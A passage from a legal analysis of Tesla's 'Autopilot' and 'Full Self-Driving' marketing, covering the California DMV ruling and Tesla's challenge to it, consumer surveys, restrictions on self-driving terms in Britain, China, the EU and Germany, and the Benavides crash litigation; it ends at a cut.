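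Other Tesla material undercut the warnings. Tesla stated in the caption of its 2016 video that the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons". According to The Star, a Tesla engineer later testified that the car had followed a mapped route and lacked the abilities shown. Cox mentioned marketing copy implying that only legal obstacles stood between Tesla and full autonomy. A buyer who believes this may read "you must supervise" as a legal formality and disregard it.

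Court decisions on food and shampoo labels suggest that the effect of a disclaimer must be judged separately for Tesla's two names, "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving." In *Williams v. Gerber Products* (2008), the Ninth Circuit considered a children's snack whose packaging pictured fruit the snack did not contain. Applying California law, the court held that shoppers need not check the ingredients list to learn that the front of the box is misleading. But in *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023), it held that a company can use the back label to clarify an ambiguous phrase on the front, in that case "Nature Fusion" on a shampoo bottle.

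By that reasoning, a disclaimer can't cure the name "Full Self-Driving", but it might cure "Autopilot". An aircraft's autopilot still needs a pilot, and Tesla has long said that it chose the name for this reason. Cox reached a different result because she thought the ambiguity was deliberate. This is probably the weakest part of her decision, because an appeal court could accept all her findings on how people understood "Autopilot" and still decide that Tesla's warnings resolved the ambiguity.

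### Years of tolerance

In December 2023 Tesla argued that the DMV had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016 and had never objected. The company said it had relied on the agency's "implicit approval", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023).

California courts can stop an agency from enforcing a rule against someone who reasonably relied on the agency's conduct, but they rarely do so when the rule protects the public. Tesla's evidence of reliance is also weak. The DMV never told the company that the names were acceptable, and Tesla could not have relied on the DMV's silence when choosing them because it chose both names before that silence began.

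Tesla also had plenty of warning from others. By November 2016, German regulators had called "Autopilot" misleading and pressed the company to change the name. In July 2019, two American campaign groups wrote to the DMV that Tesla's claims about Autopilot were illegal and asked it to investigate (Center for Auto Safety, *CWD and CAS Tesla Autopilot Letter to DMV 2019*, 2019). They had made a similar request in 2018.

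The letter also reflects poorly on the DMV. The agency did not open its investigation until almost two years later, and took another 14 months to file the accusations. That delay is hard to reconcile with its February 2026 statement that California has "zero tolerance" for misleading advertising that endangers people. The delay doesn't make the names less misleading, but it is a fair reason for a light penalty, which Tesla received.

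### No confused customer

In its brief for the hearing, Tesla argued that there was no "direct evidence of consumer confusion" and that the DMV had shown only that people *may* take the names to mean autonomous driving. After the December decision, Tesla complained that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem".

The reasonable consumer test doesn't require such a witness, and California courts treat the advertisement itself as the main evidence. The DMV relied on more than the words, giving Cox examples from Tesla's emails and social media along with user complaints, according to WardsAuto's *Tesla Faces Sales Pause in California Amid Autonomous Probe*. She also considered surveys.

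Tesla's point is somewhat persuasive for an ambiguous name. In Lanham Act suits between competitors, judges generally require evidence from consumers if a claim is only misleading, but not if it is literally false. Under a similar rule in California, the finding on "Full Self-Driving" would stand, but surveys would be crucial to the finding on "Autopilot".

### What studies of names have found

The best-known survey was published in 2019 by Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. It asked more than 2,000 drivers about driver-assistance systems, telling them the systems' names but not who made them. Asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. The figure was 33% or lower for each of the other four names, including Cadillac's "Super Cruise", the only one of the five systems that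 let drivers take their hands off the wheel. About 6% thought they could safely nap while using "Autopilot", compared with 3% for the others.

Teoh gave respondents only the names, so the names almost certainly caused the differences in their answers. Car buyers know more than the name, though, and the survey left out the warnings Tesla relies on. It can therefore show that "Autopilot" needs correcting, but not whether Tesla's warnings corrected it. Tesla objected that the respondents were not representative of its owners, and remarked that the IIHS would presumably object to the word "automobile" as well.

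In 2022, Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the IIHS published a survey of about 600 regular users of three driver-assistance systems. It found that 53% of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Many of these drivers overtrusted their cars even though they had seen the manuals and heard the alerts. But Super Cruise, the most trusted system, had a fairly modest name, and its users' confidence may instead have come from driving hands-free with a camera checking that they watched the road.

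In 2020, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity set up by the American motoring organisation AAA, briefed 90 people on the same driver-assistance system under one of two invented names. The "AutonoDrive" group heard mostly about what the system could do, while the "DriveAssist" group heard more about its limits and the driver's responsibilities. People in the "AutonoDrive" group were more likely to overestimate the system. Because the briefing changed along with the name, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the name, but it does resemble an advertising campaign, where the name and the sales pitch usually give the same impression.

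In November 2016, Tesla answered its German critics with an online survey of owners, and said 98% of respondents understood what Autopilot did and where its limits were (Korosec, 2016, *Tesla to Germany*). Those owners had already bought and used the system, so the survey is weak evidence of what people believed when they were deciding whether to pay for it.

A poll from the California case is more relevant. Tesla hired a polling expert, whose results suggested that the names left roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused about what the systems could do, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. How much that figure matters depends largely on what "partly confused" covers, since someone who doesn't know whether the car changes lanes by itself is confused, but not dangerously so.

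Misleading a third of consumers could easily be enough to make a name deceptive. In California a plaintiff must show that a significant portion of the public, or of the seller's target customers, could probably be misled. The FTC considers whether a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers would be misled. In *Firestone v. FTC* (1973), a case about a tyre advertised as "The Safe Tire", a federal appeals court said it would be hard to overturn the FTC's finding of deception if the advertisement had misled 10% or 15% of buyers.

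A controlled test of Tesla's order page would be the most helpful evidence for a court. One group would see the real page with all its warnings, and a similar group would see the same page with a plain name such as "Driver Assist". Suppose 35% of the first group and 15% of the second thought the car could drive unsupervised. The name would then account for about 20 percentage points, and the other 15 would be confusion that people would have had anyway. None of the published studies does quite this. The IIHS name survey did not include the warnings, and the AAA experiment did not hold the sales pitch constant.

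### Free speech

Tesla told the DMV in 2023 that the state's advertising rules restricted speech that was "truthful and nonmisleading". The First Amendment protects advertising, but less strongly than political speech. Under the test the Supreme Court set out in *Central Hudson* (1980), the government can ban misleading advertisements. To restrict an advertisement that isn't misleading, it must show that the restriction directly serves a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary.

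The First Amendment defence therefore can't protect a name that is actually misleading. Tesla first has to win the argument about what its names conveyed, and if it does, it will hardly need the defence. The defence fails on Cox's finding that "Full Self-Driving Capability" was plainly false.

"Autopilot" is again the closer case. In *In re R.M.J.* (1982), a case about lawyers' advertising, the Supreme Court held that a state may not completely ban information that is only potentially misleading if the advertiser could present it in a way that doesn't deceive. Tesla can argue that "Autopilot" doesn't deceive when it appears with a prominent warning. The DMV can point to *Friedman v. Rogers* (1979), in which the Court let Texas forbid optometrists to practise under trade names, partly because a trade name has no fixed meaning and is easy to misuse.

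The exact wording of the DMV's demand could matter a great deal, because an order to explain a name is easier to defend than an order to drop it. In December 2025 the DMV told Tesla to "take action" on its use of "autopilot", which seems to leave room for a qualifier. In February it described the required action as no longer using the term.

The free-speech defence would worry regulators more if it covered Musk's forecasts, because a chief executive who discusses technology in an interview is doing more than advertising a car. But in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court treated Nike's press releases and letters about conditions in its suppliers' factories as commercial speech, because the company was making factual claims about its own business to likely customers. Musk's claims about Tesla's cars would probably fall into the same category.

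Tesla also claimed a right to a jury, according to Daily Journal's *Tesla says 7th Amendment bans DMV trial over Autopilot advertising* (2025). That argument is weakened because the Seventh Amendment guarantees juries in federal civil cases, and the Supreme Court has never extended it to the states.

### Tesla's suit to erase the finding

Tesla sued the DMV on 13 February 2026, four days before the agency confirmed that the company had complied. It asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court (case number 26STCP00629) to vacate an order that it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser. Tesla called the order "deeply flawed", as reported in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (Konnath, 2026).

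The suit repeats most of Tesla's earlier defences and adds complaints about the hearing. According to Gear Crushers' *Tesla Appeals California Autopilot Ruling on First Amendment Grounds*, Tesla objects that the DMV called only one expert, who was neither a linguist nor a marketing specialist, and offered no evidence that the systems were unsafe. Tesla also argues that Cox denied it a fair process under the Fourteenth Amendment by sending her proposal to the DMV without Tesla's knowledge.

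The complaint about the expert is the more promising of these, at least for "Autopilot", because that finding depends on how ordinary people understand an ambiguous word. The systems' safety is largely irrelevant, since the DMV had accused Tesla of misleading advertising, not of selling a dangerous car.

Much will depend on how closely the court reviews the evidence. When an agency takes away a licence, California judges usually weigh the evidence for themselves. Tesla would benefit from that approach, but the DMV can reply that it never suspended a licence.

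Tesla obeyed the order, but its challenge keeps the decision from becoming final. That makes it harder for car buyers to use Cox's findings in their own lawsuits, because California courts generally require an agency's decision to be final before its findings from a trial-like hearing can settle the same issue in a later case. Buyers like LoSavio would have trouble anyway, because Cox ruled on advertisements from 2021 and 2022, years after LoSavio bought his car. The DMV has said it will defend the decision in court, and the case still appeared undecided in early December 2026.

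## Laws that forbid particular words

California's case over the names of Tesla's driver-assistance features took almost five years, and much of it concerned what ordinary people thought the names meant. A government can avoid most of that argument by reserving words such as "self-driving" for vehicles that meet a legal standard. Whoever enforces the rule then only has to show that the company used the word and that the car didn't qualify.

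Few rules on driver assistance simply forbid particular words. Britain has a list of forbidden words, which takes effect in January 2027. California and the United Nations forbid a misleading impression, whatever words create it, and Chinese officials have tried both methods.

| Rule | Forbidden claim | Who is liable | Penalty | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, section 78 | Any of eight listed terms, in promoting or supplying a vehicle that the state has not authorised as self-driving | Any business that uses the term or permits its use; company officers who consented or were negligent | Unlimited fine, up to two years in prison, or both | No; starts 7 January 2027 |
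| Britain, section 79 | Anything likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself | As for section 78 | As for section 78 | No; starts 7 January 2027 |
| California, section 24011.5 | A name or description that would lead a reasonable person to think a Level 2 feature makes the car autonomous, or does something it doesn't do | Manufacturers and dealers | Counts as misleading advertising, so the DMV can act against the company's licence | Yes, since 1 January 2023 |
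| China, Advertising Law and 2025 instructions | False or misleading advertising; officials also told makers to stop calling driver assistance "autonomous" | Mainly the advertiser | Usually three to five times the cost of the advertising, and more for repeat offenders | The law, yes; a more specific notice appeared in draft in August 2025 |
| UN Regulation 171 | Information that misleads customers about a system's abilities, limits or level of automation | The manufacturer | Possible loss of the system's approval; no fine of its own | Yes, since September 2024, in countries that apply it |

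### Britain's eight terms

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets a minister reserve words for vehicles that the state has authorised as self-driving. A business that uses a reserved word to promote or supply any other vehicle to the public commits an offence under section 78. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the word misled anyone, or that the business meant it to.

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2025) reports "strong support" for the list in a government consultation that opened in June 2025. A minister signed the regulations on 1 July 2026 and laid them before Parliament six days later, according to UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026) lists the eight terms as "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous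 driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". The ban also covers other grammatical forms, and the Department for Transport gave "drives itself" and "driving themselves" as examples in its consultation.

A company can still market a feature as "autonomous emergency braking". Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* explains that companies can use "automated" and "autonomous" for single features, as long as the description doesn't suggest that the whole vehicle drives itself.

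"Autopilot", the name that caused the most difficulty in California, isn't on the list. Neither are "robotaxi" and "AI driver", which the government left to section 79, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles*. That section covers communications likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorised vehicle can travel "autonomously, safely and legally". It works much like ordinary deception law, except that the court must assume an unauthorised vehicle can't travel that way. A company therefore can't defend itself by showing how well its car drives, but it can avoid conviction by proving it took all reasonable precautions against confusing people.

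Section 78 has no equivalent defence, which matters for a name such as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". California's DMV accepted "(Supervised)" as a sufficient warning. In Britain the name would still contain "self-driving", and the only defence based on meaning applies when nobody could reasonably connect the term with automation. That defence could cover a car-hire firm advertising a "self-drive" holiday, but not Tesla. Laura Ayre, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Car makers face 'self-driving' marketing restrictions in Britain*, singled out "legacy branding" for companies to review before January.

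The offences also cover software, so a company can't avoid them by selling the self-driving package separately from the car. They apply wherever the company publishes the words, provided it could expect drivers in Great Britain to see them. A chief executive who posts from Texas about a car on sale in Britain could in theory commit an offence, although British authorities would have trouble enforcing a conviction and could act more easily against the company's British business. Under Schedule 5 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the minister can ask a court for an injunction against someone "likely to commit" an offence, and so might stop a campaign before it starts.

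Neither offence provides refunds for buyers. Britain relies on a general consumer statute for that, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Morgan Lewis notes that under the Act, the Competition and Markets Authority can order redress without going to court first, and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

### California's ban on an impression

California lawmakers passed section 24011.5 of the Vehicle Code in 2022 as Senate Bill 1398. The text, in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 24011.5*, prohibits manufacturers and dealers from naming or marketing a Level 2 feature in language that "implies or would otherwise lead a reasonable person to believe" that the car can function as an autonomous vehicle. California defines an autonomous vehicle as one whose technology meets SAE Level 3, 4 or 5. The section also prohibits claims that the feature has "functionality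 not actually included" in it, but it does not list specific forbidden words.

Buyers must get a separate notice that names the feature and explains what it can and cannot do. Owners must get another notice whenever a software update adds a Level 2 feature.

Foley & Lardner's *New California Law Regulating Semiautonomous Vehicles Effective on January 1, 2023* points out that a breach of section 24011.5 counts as a misleading advertisement under section 11713. The DMV had already used that older section against Tesla's names, so the new law added less to the agency's power than its supporters might have hoped. It does make clear that a name alone can break the rules. But it keeps the reasonable person test, so a company can still argue about surveys, context and disclaimers, as Tesla did. The DMV accepted "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in February 2026, three years after section 24011.5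 took effect, which suggests that the agency doesn't treat the section as a ban on the word "self-driving".

### China's instructions to automakers

In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 electric car crashed on a motorway in Anhui province, killing three students. Its driver-assistance system had been steering until seconds before the impact. On 16 April, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in representatives of nearly 60 companies and told them not to exaggerate what such systems could do. According to press reports of the meeting, officials said that advertisements should use the term "combined driver assistance" instead of terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving". They also restricted testing and improving these systems through frequent software updates to customers' cars.

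The ministry can give instructions quickly at a meeting, and a company that needs its approval for the next model has good reason to obey. But outsiders can't easily tell exactly which words the ministry has banned, or what would happen to a company that used one. In August 2025, the ministry and China's market regulator proposed a firmer rule in a draft notice, which would bar companies from using names or marketing to suggest that driver assistance is automated driving or has abilities it lacks. It is unclear whether a final version has taken effect.

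The Advertising Law applies in any case. If regulators cannot work out what a misleading advertisement cost, they can fine the advertiser between 200,000 and 1 million yuan (roughly $28,000 to $140,000), or up to 2 million yuan in serious cases. A large automaker would lose far more from a delayed product approval.

### UN Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171 sets technical standards for systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Countries that apply it, including European Union members, can approve a compliant system for sale. The United States doesn't take part in this arrangement. Most of the regulation covers matters such as driver monitoring, but it also requires that a manufacturer's information not mislead customers about the system's capabilities, limits or level of automation.

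This makes honest description a condition of approval. An authority can object to the marketing while the company is still waiting for permission to sell, which is when the authority has the most influence. But the wording is vague and lists no specific names, so authorities in two countries could reasonably disagree about whether "Autopilot" misleads people.

### The Munich judgment on "Autopilot"

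Germany relied on a court to judge the advertisement, which is slower than forbidding a word by law. Its Federal Motor Transport Authority had warned owners to stay alert and had written to Tesla in October 2016 demanding that "the misleading term Autopilot is no longer used" (Fortune, 2016), but Tesla kept the name.

The eventual lawsuit came from the Wettbewerbszentrale, a private association that some English-language reports mistook for a government agency. Ottofülling (2025), in *Automotive Fallrechtspraxis unter wettbewerbsrechtlichen Aspekten*, explains that in Germany businesses police unfair competition themselves, rather than a public authority, through rivals' lawsuits and through associations that have a statutory right to seek injunctions. The Wettbewerbszentrale was founded in 1912 and has more than 1,100 member companies.

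In July 2019, the association formally warned Tesla about its Model 3 order page. It objected to "Autopilot", to the phrase "Volles Potenzial für autonomes Fahren" ("full potential for autonomous driving"), and to a promise of automatic city driving "by the end of the year". In *Irreführende Werbeaussagen über Fahrassistenzsysteme eines Pkw* (2020), the Munich Regional Court upheld the whole claim and set a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Tesla had already missed its end-of-2019 deadline for city driving when the court ruled in July 2020.

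The judges' reasoning on "potential" is the most useful part of the judgment for claims about the future. Tesla argued that the word obviously meant the car was not yet autonomous. The judges thought buyers would take it to mean that the car already had the basic equipment, and that minor upgrades or a change in the law would make it autonomous. A word that tells buyers a car is not yet autonomous can therefore still mislead them about how close it is to becoming so. Tesla had also told the court in its defence that its cars' equipment already made them capable, in principle, of driving completely independently, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's later admission about Hardware 3.

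The court also rejected the disclaimer at the bottom of the page, because buyers couldn't tell which "currently activated functions" it covered or whether some autonomous functions were already switched on. Tesla added that approval could take longer "je nach Rechtsprechung", which means "depending on case law" and was probably a mistranslation of "depending on the jurisdiction". The judges said this gave the false impression that German courts approve autonomous cars. They gave no weight to Tesla's survey on the meaning of "Autopilot", because only Tesla drivers took part.

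Tesla appealed and won the dispute over the names. In October 2021 the Munich Higher Regional Court decided that visitors to the website would understand that Teslas in Germany could not drive autonomously and were not allowed to, according to Basic Thinking (2022). On 28 July 2022 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, refused to hear a further appeal, as Silicon UK's *Tesla Allowed To Continue Autonomous Driving Advertising In Germany* reported, so it never ruled on what "Autopilot" means.

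Tesla could keep using the names, but electrive's *Autopilot doesn't keep quite what it promises in Germany* (2022) noted that references to future features were the one exception to its victory. Reports differ on what the court required. autoevolution wrote that Tesla had to stop promising features "by the end of the year" and changed the phrase to "in the near future". Loveday (2022), in *Tesla Reportedly Wins Autopilot & FSD Marketing Lawsuit In Germany*, reported almost the opposite, that Tesla had to give an actual date. autoevolution's account is more plausible, because the association had asked the court to ban a dated promise, and an injunction of this kind prohibits statements. If that account is right, Tesla complied by replacing a dated forecast with a less informative one.

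### The French order

France's consumer-protection authority, the DGCCRF, can issue orders itself. After complaints on a government website, it investigated Tesla's French subsidiary in 2023 and 2024. In June 2025 it announced that Tesla had four months to end several practices, including misleading claims that its cars could drive fully autonomously, with a penalty of €50,000 for each day of delay. The order also covered ordinary retail problems, such as late refunds and missing delivery dates.

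French and German law on misleading advertising derive from the same EU directive, whose test is how an average, reasonably attentive consumer would understand a claim. The German appeal judges thought such a consumer would not be fooled, while the French officials thought Tesla's claims deceptive. They assessed different advertisements several years apart, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but they offer little guidance to a company planning one European campaign. It is unclear whether Tesla met the French deadline or ever paid the daily penalty.

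### How "Full Self-Driving" became "Tesla Assisted Driving"

Tesla dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe in October 2026 without a court order. It needed approval for the system country by country. Dutch regulators approved a restricted version in April but stressed that a vehicle with the system "is not self-driving", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Tesla had said in 2025 that it was seeking European approval partly under Regulation 171.

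On 6 October Germany's transport ministry said the name was misleading because the system doesn't take over the whole driving task. Lambert reports that Tesla had offered the new name, "Tesla Assisted Driving", in September talks with the transport minister, Steffen Bilger. The two sides also agreed that the system could exceed the speed limit by no more than 10%, and Bilger said he wanted Tesla drivers across the EU to have it as soon as possible. This was the second time Tesla had renamed the technology, according to ntv's *Tesla nennt Fahrassistent nicht mehr selbstfahrend* (2026).

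German officials asked Tesla for a name change in 2016, without success. In 2026 they could offer their support for EU-wide approval in return, and this seems to have achieved more than the three years of litigation in Munich did. But a regulator who bargains over a name may accept a new one without requiring changes to the rest of the advertising, and Tesla's German page kept most of its old sales pitch.

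### One promise under each rule

Suppose an automaker advertises a Level 2 car with the sentence "This car will drive itself after a future update," and the claim is true. The software works in private tests, and the company expects to release it within a year.

In Britain the advertisement will be an offence from 7 January 2027, because it uses the words "drive itself" about the car as a whole and the state hasn't authorised the car. Section 78 has no exception for the future tense, and truth is no defence. It is less clear whether the advertisement would breach section 79, because it implies that the car can't drive itself yet, so most readers would not be confused about what the car can do now.

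The same sentence would probably be lawful under California's section 24011.5, which concerns whether a feature "allows" autonomous driving or "has" a function, both in the present tense. That could change if the company put the sentence next to a Level 2 package already on sale, because a reasonable buyer might then think the package includes the future ability. The general rules on false advertising would apply either way, and would matter much more if the forecast were a guess.

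A Chinese automaker would be unwise to publish the sentence, because "drive itself" is very close to the terms that officials reportedly told companies to drop. The company would also need official clearance for the update. Under Regulation 171, an approval authority would probably ask whether the sentence makes drivers overestimate the present system. A prominent statement that drivers must supervise the system might satisfy the authority.

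Under German and French law, the outcome depends mainly on the evidence. EU rules let courts and authorities require a company to prove its factual claims, and this company has test results. The Munich appeal ruling makes a vague promise safer than a deadline, so the sentence might withstand a challenge as written but become riskier if the company added "by December".

### What a word list gains and loses

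A list is easy to follow. A company lawyer can check for Britain's eight terms with a text search instead of weighing every tense and condition in a forecast. Prosecutors also save time because they don't need a linguist or a survey. The ETSC (2025), a European road-safety group, supported reserving the words to prevent confusion between assisted and automated driving. The British government argued that overselling driver assistance also damages trust in cars that can drive themselves.

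However, such a list is slow to create. Britain passed its Act in May 2024 and will have taken more than two and a half years to bring the list into force. The Munich case took three years from the first warning to the final decision, so a list saves time only when officials use it repeatedly.

A list of restricted words can also mislead people about the cars that are allowed to use them. ITS UK (2025), an industry body for transport technology, asked whether a company could call a car "self-driving" if it drives itself only in certain conditions. The word could legally describe both a car that drives itself on every road and one that does so only in motorway traffic jams. The group wanted each term to have a clear definition.

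The larger objection is that section 78 prohibits accurate statements. Company lawyers recommend candid forecasts such as "We are developing software intended to let the car drive itself. It may not work." In a British advertisement for an unauthorised car, that statement would be an offence. Read literally, the section also prohibits the warning "This car cannot drive itself", because "drive itself" plainly refers to automation. A prosecutor would be foolish to bring that case, and a court might well reject it, but a cautious company may avoid the phrase anyway. In the United States, a ban this broad would face a serious First Amendment challenge. California mostly avoids this problem by banning only language that would mislead a reasonable person.

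Buyers lose less information than it seems, because the company can choose other words. "We are working on software that will take over all the driving, but you must supervise the car until then" contains none of the eight terms and gives the buyer as much information as the banned version.

A dishonest company can also avoid the listed words by saying, "Next year you'll be able to sleep on the way to work." Section 79 might not cover this claim either, since the offence concerns what a vehicle is capable of, and the claim is about next year. The Act is mainly designed to stop drivers from trusting current cars too much. A British buyer who paid for a promised capability that never arrived would still have to rely on general consumer law, and somebody would have to prove that the forecast was misleading when the company made it.

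## How advertising becomes evidence after a crash

Legislators ban words such as "self-driving" to stop drivers from trusting a car too much. After a crash, lawyers for the injured try to prove that such misplaced trust caused the injury. They can also use an automaker's advertising to show how safe ordinary people expected the car to be, and for that purpose it may not matter whether the driver saw the advertising.

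### From an advertisement to a product claim

American courts mostly judge a car's design by the consumer-expectation test, the risk-utility test, or both. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the car is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and not using that alternative made the car unreasonably dangerous.

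Advertising matters most under the consumer-expectation test, because manufacturers help create those expectations through their ads. In *Leichtamer v. American Motors* (1981), a Jeep pitched over on an off-road slope and injured two passengers. The Ohio Supreme Court held that jurors could consider the company's television commercials, which showed Jeeps on steep hills, when deciding how safe a buyer would expect the car to be on such terrain.

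The commercials also helped show that the company intended or expected off-road driving. A manufacturer can often defend itself by proving that someone misused its product, but not if it should have foreseen the misuse. An automaker that publishes a video of a driver with no hands on the wheel will struggle to argue that hands-free driving was unforeseeable.

Manufacturers have no duty to warn people of an obvious danger, and reassuring advertising can make a danger less obvious. It can also weaken a warning the manufacturer gave. In 1973 the California Supreme Court accepted that a jury could hold the drug company Parke-Davis liable because its sales campaign for an antibiotic had weakened its own warnings.

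Sometimes the advertisement is the basis of the claim. Under section 402B of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a seller who publicly misrepresents a material fact about a product is liable to a consumer who justifiably relies on it and gets hurt, even if the seller was honest and careful. The rule draws on *Baxter v. Ford Motor Co.* (1932). Ford's sales literature described a windshield as shatterproof, but a pebble broke it and the driver lost an eye. When the case returned to the Washington Supreme Court in 1934, the court rejected Ford's defense that nobody made a better windshield. Section 9 of the *Restatement (Third)* keeps the rule, and the injured person does not have to prove that the product was defective.

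This rule is hard to apply to a forecast because a prediction about "next year" is hard to describe as a fact about the car. It applies more easily to the Hardware Statement, at least to the version that compared the car's safety with a human driver's.

Finally, advertising can support punitive damages. A company that knew of a danger and kept telling the public the product was safe looks worse to a jury than one that said nothing.

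| Route | What the advertising helps to prove | Must anyone have relied on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | What ordinary consumers expected, or that the company should have foreseen the misuse | No, but the defect must have helped cause the injury |
| Failure to warn | That the danger was not obvious, or that the sales message undercut the warnings | Not on the advertising, but a better warning must have been likely to prevent the injury |
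| Misrepresentation | The false statement itself | Yes, and some states require reliance by the injured person |
| Punitive damages | That the company knew of the danger and disregarded it | Not always, but the conduct must be connected to this plaintiff's injury |

### The Key Largo crash

The leading case is *Benavides v. Tesla*. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out what happened. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home to Key Largo with Autopilot on. The software limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee used the accelerator to reach 62 mph while Autopilot kept steering. He was on the phone to an airline, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. He dropped the phone and bent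 down to find it.

The road ended at a T-junction. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot shut off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 150 feet away. The car hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, died, and Dillon Angulo suffered serious injuries.

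McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, about 11 seconds away at that speed. In three months of owning the car, he had collected 23 "strikeouts", meaning Autopilot had switched itself off 23 times because he ignored too many of its warnings. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On this trip, he had ignored enough warnings to earn one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

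McGee's testimony about what he believed helped both sides. He knew that the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop for stop signs, and that he was responsible for it at all times. But he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and he expected it to stop for a parked car.

### Which claims reached the jury

In June 2025, before trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two of the four claims made by Benavides's family and Angulo. They had no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design, as a manufacturing defect claim requires. Their negligent misrepresentation claim failed because neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said. WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, called the ruling an early win for Tesla.

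The reliance ruling matters because most people whom a distracted driver hits have no connection to the driver's car. Courts in other states may rule differently. In *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997), which the plaintiffs cited, a student said that a school official had molested her after other schools gave him glowing references. The California Supreme Court let her sue over the references, which she had never read, because the school that hired him had relied on them. A pedestrian in California could make a similar argument about a driver who relied on an advertisement, but Bloom held that Florida law did not allow it.

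The judge let the design claim go to trial on theories that did not require proof of reliance on Tesla's advertising. The plaintiffs argued that drivers could turn on Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that Tesla did too little to check that they were watching the road. Their experts noted that GM's Super Cruise was already limited to suitable roads. In 2017, after an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, had recommended such limits to six automakers, including Tesla, which never replied.

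On the failure-to-warn claim, Tesla argued that everybody knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought the question was instead whether an ordinary person would know the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she cited the name "Autopilot", Musk's claims and Tesla's published safety figures as reasons for doubt. She wrote that whether McGee knew of those claims was "irrelevant" because the test was objective.

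Tesla's warnings did not settle the matter either. The messages on the car's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention that someone might die if they disobeyed, so Bloom treated them as instructions, not warnings. The owner's manual did mention death, but McGee had not read it, which in Florida would normally defeat a claim that its warnings were inadequate. But Tesla had supplied the manual on the car's touchscreen, and an expert said the warnings were hard to find. Bloom let the jury decide whether Tesla was partly to blame for McGee not reading them.

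### How the jury heard Musk's forecasts

Tesla asked Judge Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida to exclude Musk's public statements and its promotional video. She admitted them as evidence of what consumers expected in her *Omnibus Order on Parties’ Motions in Limine*. She allowed Tesla to object at trial to any statement that was clearly forward-looking or clearly about fully self-driving cars, but she found that Musk often seemed to be discussing Autopilot in general and noted that Tesla was regularly updating it.

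She gave a similar answer about the 2016 video of a car driving itself. Tesla argued that the video showed capabilities it hoped to achieve, as an accompanying blog post explained, but people could watch the video without reading the post. An automaker that wants a court to treat a demonstration as a forecast should therefore state in the demonstration itself that the capabilities shown are ones it hopes to achieve.

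Some of the most relevant statements were not forecasts of self-driving. In September 2016, Musk said Tesla's radar would make the car brake for anything large and dense in its path, even "an alien spaceship". He thought it would work better with Autopilot on. This is close to what McGee expected the car to do about the Tahoe.

Other statements mixed claims about the present with predictions. Shortly before the crash, Musk compared human drivers to lift operators and predicted that human intervention would soon make cars less safe. He expected Autopilot to keep checking for hands on the wheel for "at least six months or something like that". A listener could reasonably conclude that the system was already very good.

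In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) complained that the plaintiffs "blew past" Bloom's limit "again and again" by using statements about complete autonomy. It argued that such evidence could not show what consumers expected from a 2019 car, and that admitting it would discourage companies from making "visionary projections". This argument for protecting forecasts has some force in a crash case, since the 1995 safe harbour for forecasts does not apply and Tesla had to rely on an ordinary relevance objection.

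The advertising's effect on the verdict is hard to determine. According to Tesla, Bloom ruled at the end of the evidence that the jury could not use Musk's statements to decide whether Tesla deserved punishment, because McGee had never heard them. Tesla says the plaintiffs' lawyers still urged the jury to send the company a message about its words. It also says that Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, told the press that the jury had awarded punitive damages because Tesla covered up data from the car, which Tesla denies doing. If Cummings is right, the punitive damages, which were the largest part of the award, had little to do with advertising.

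### Tesla's defence

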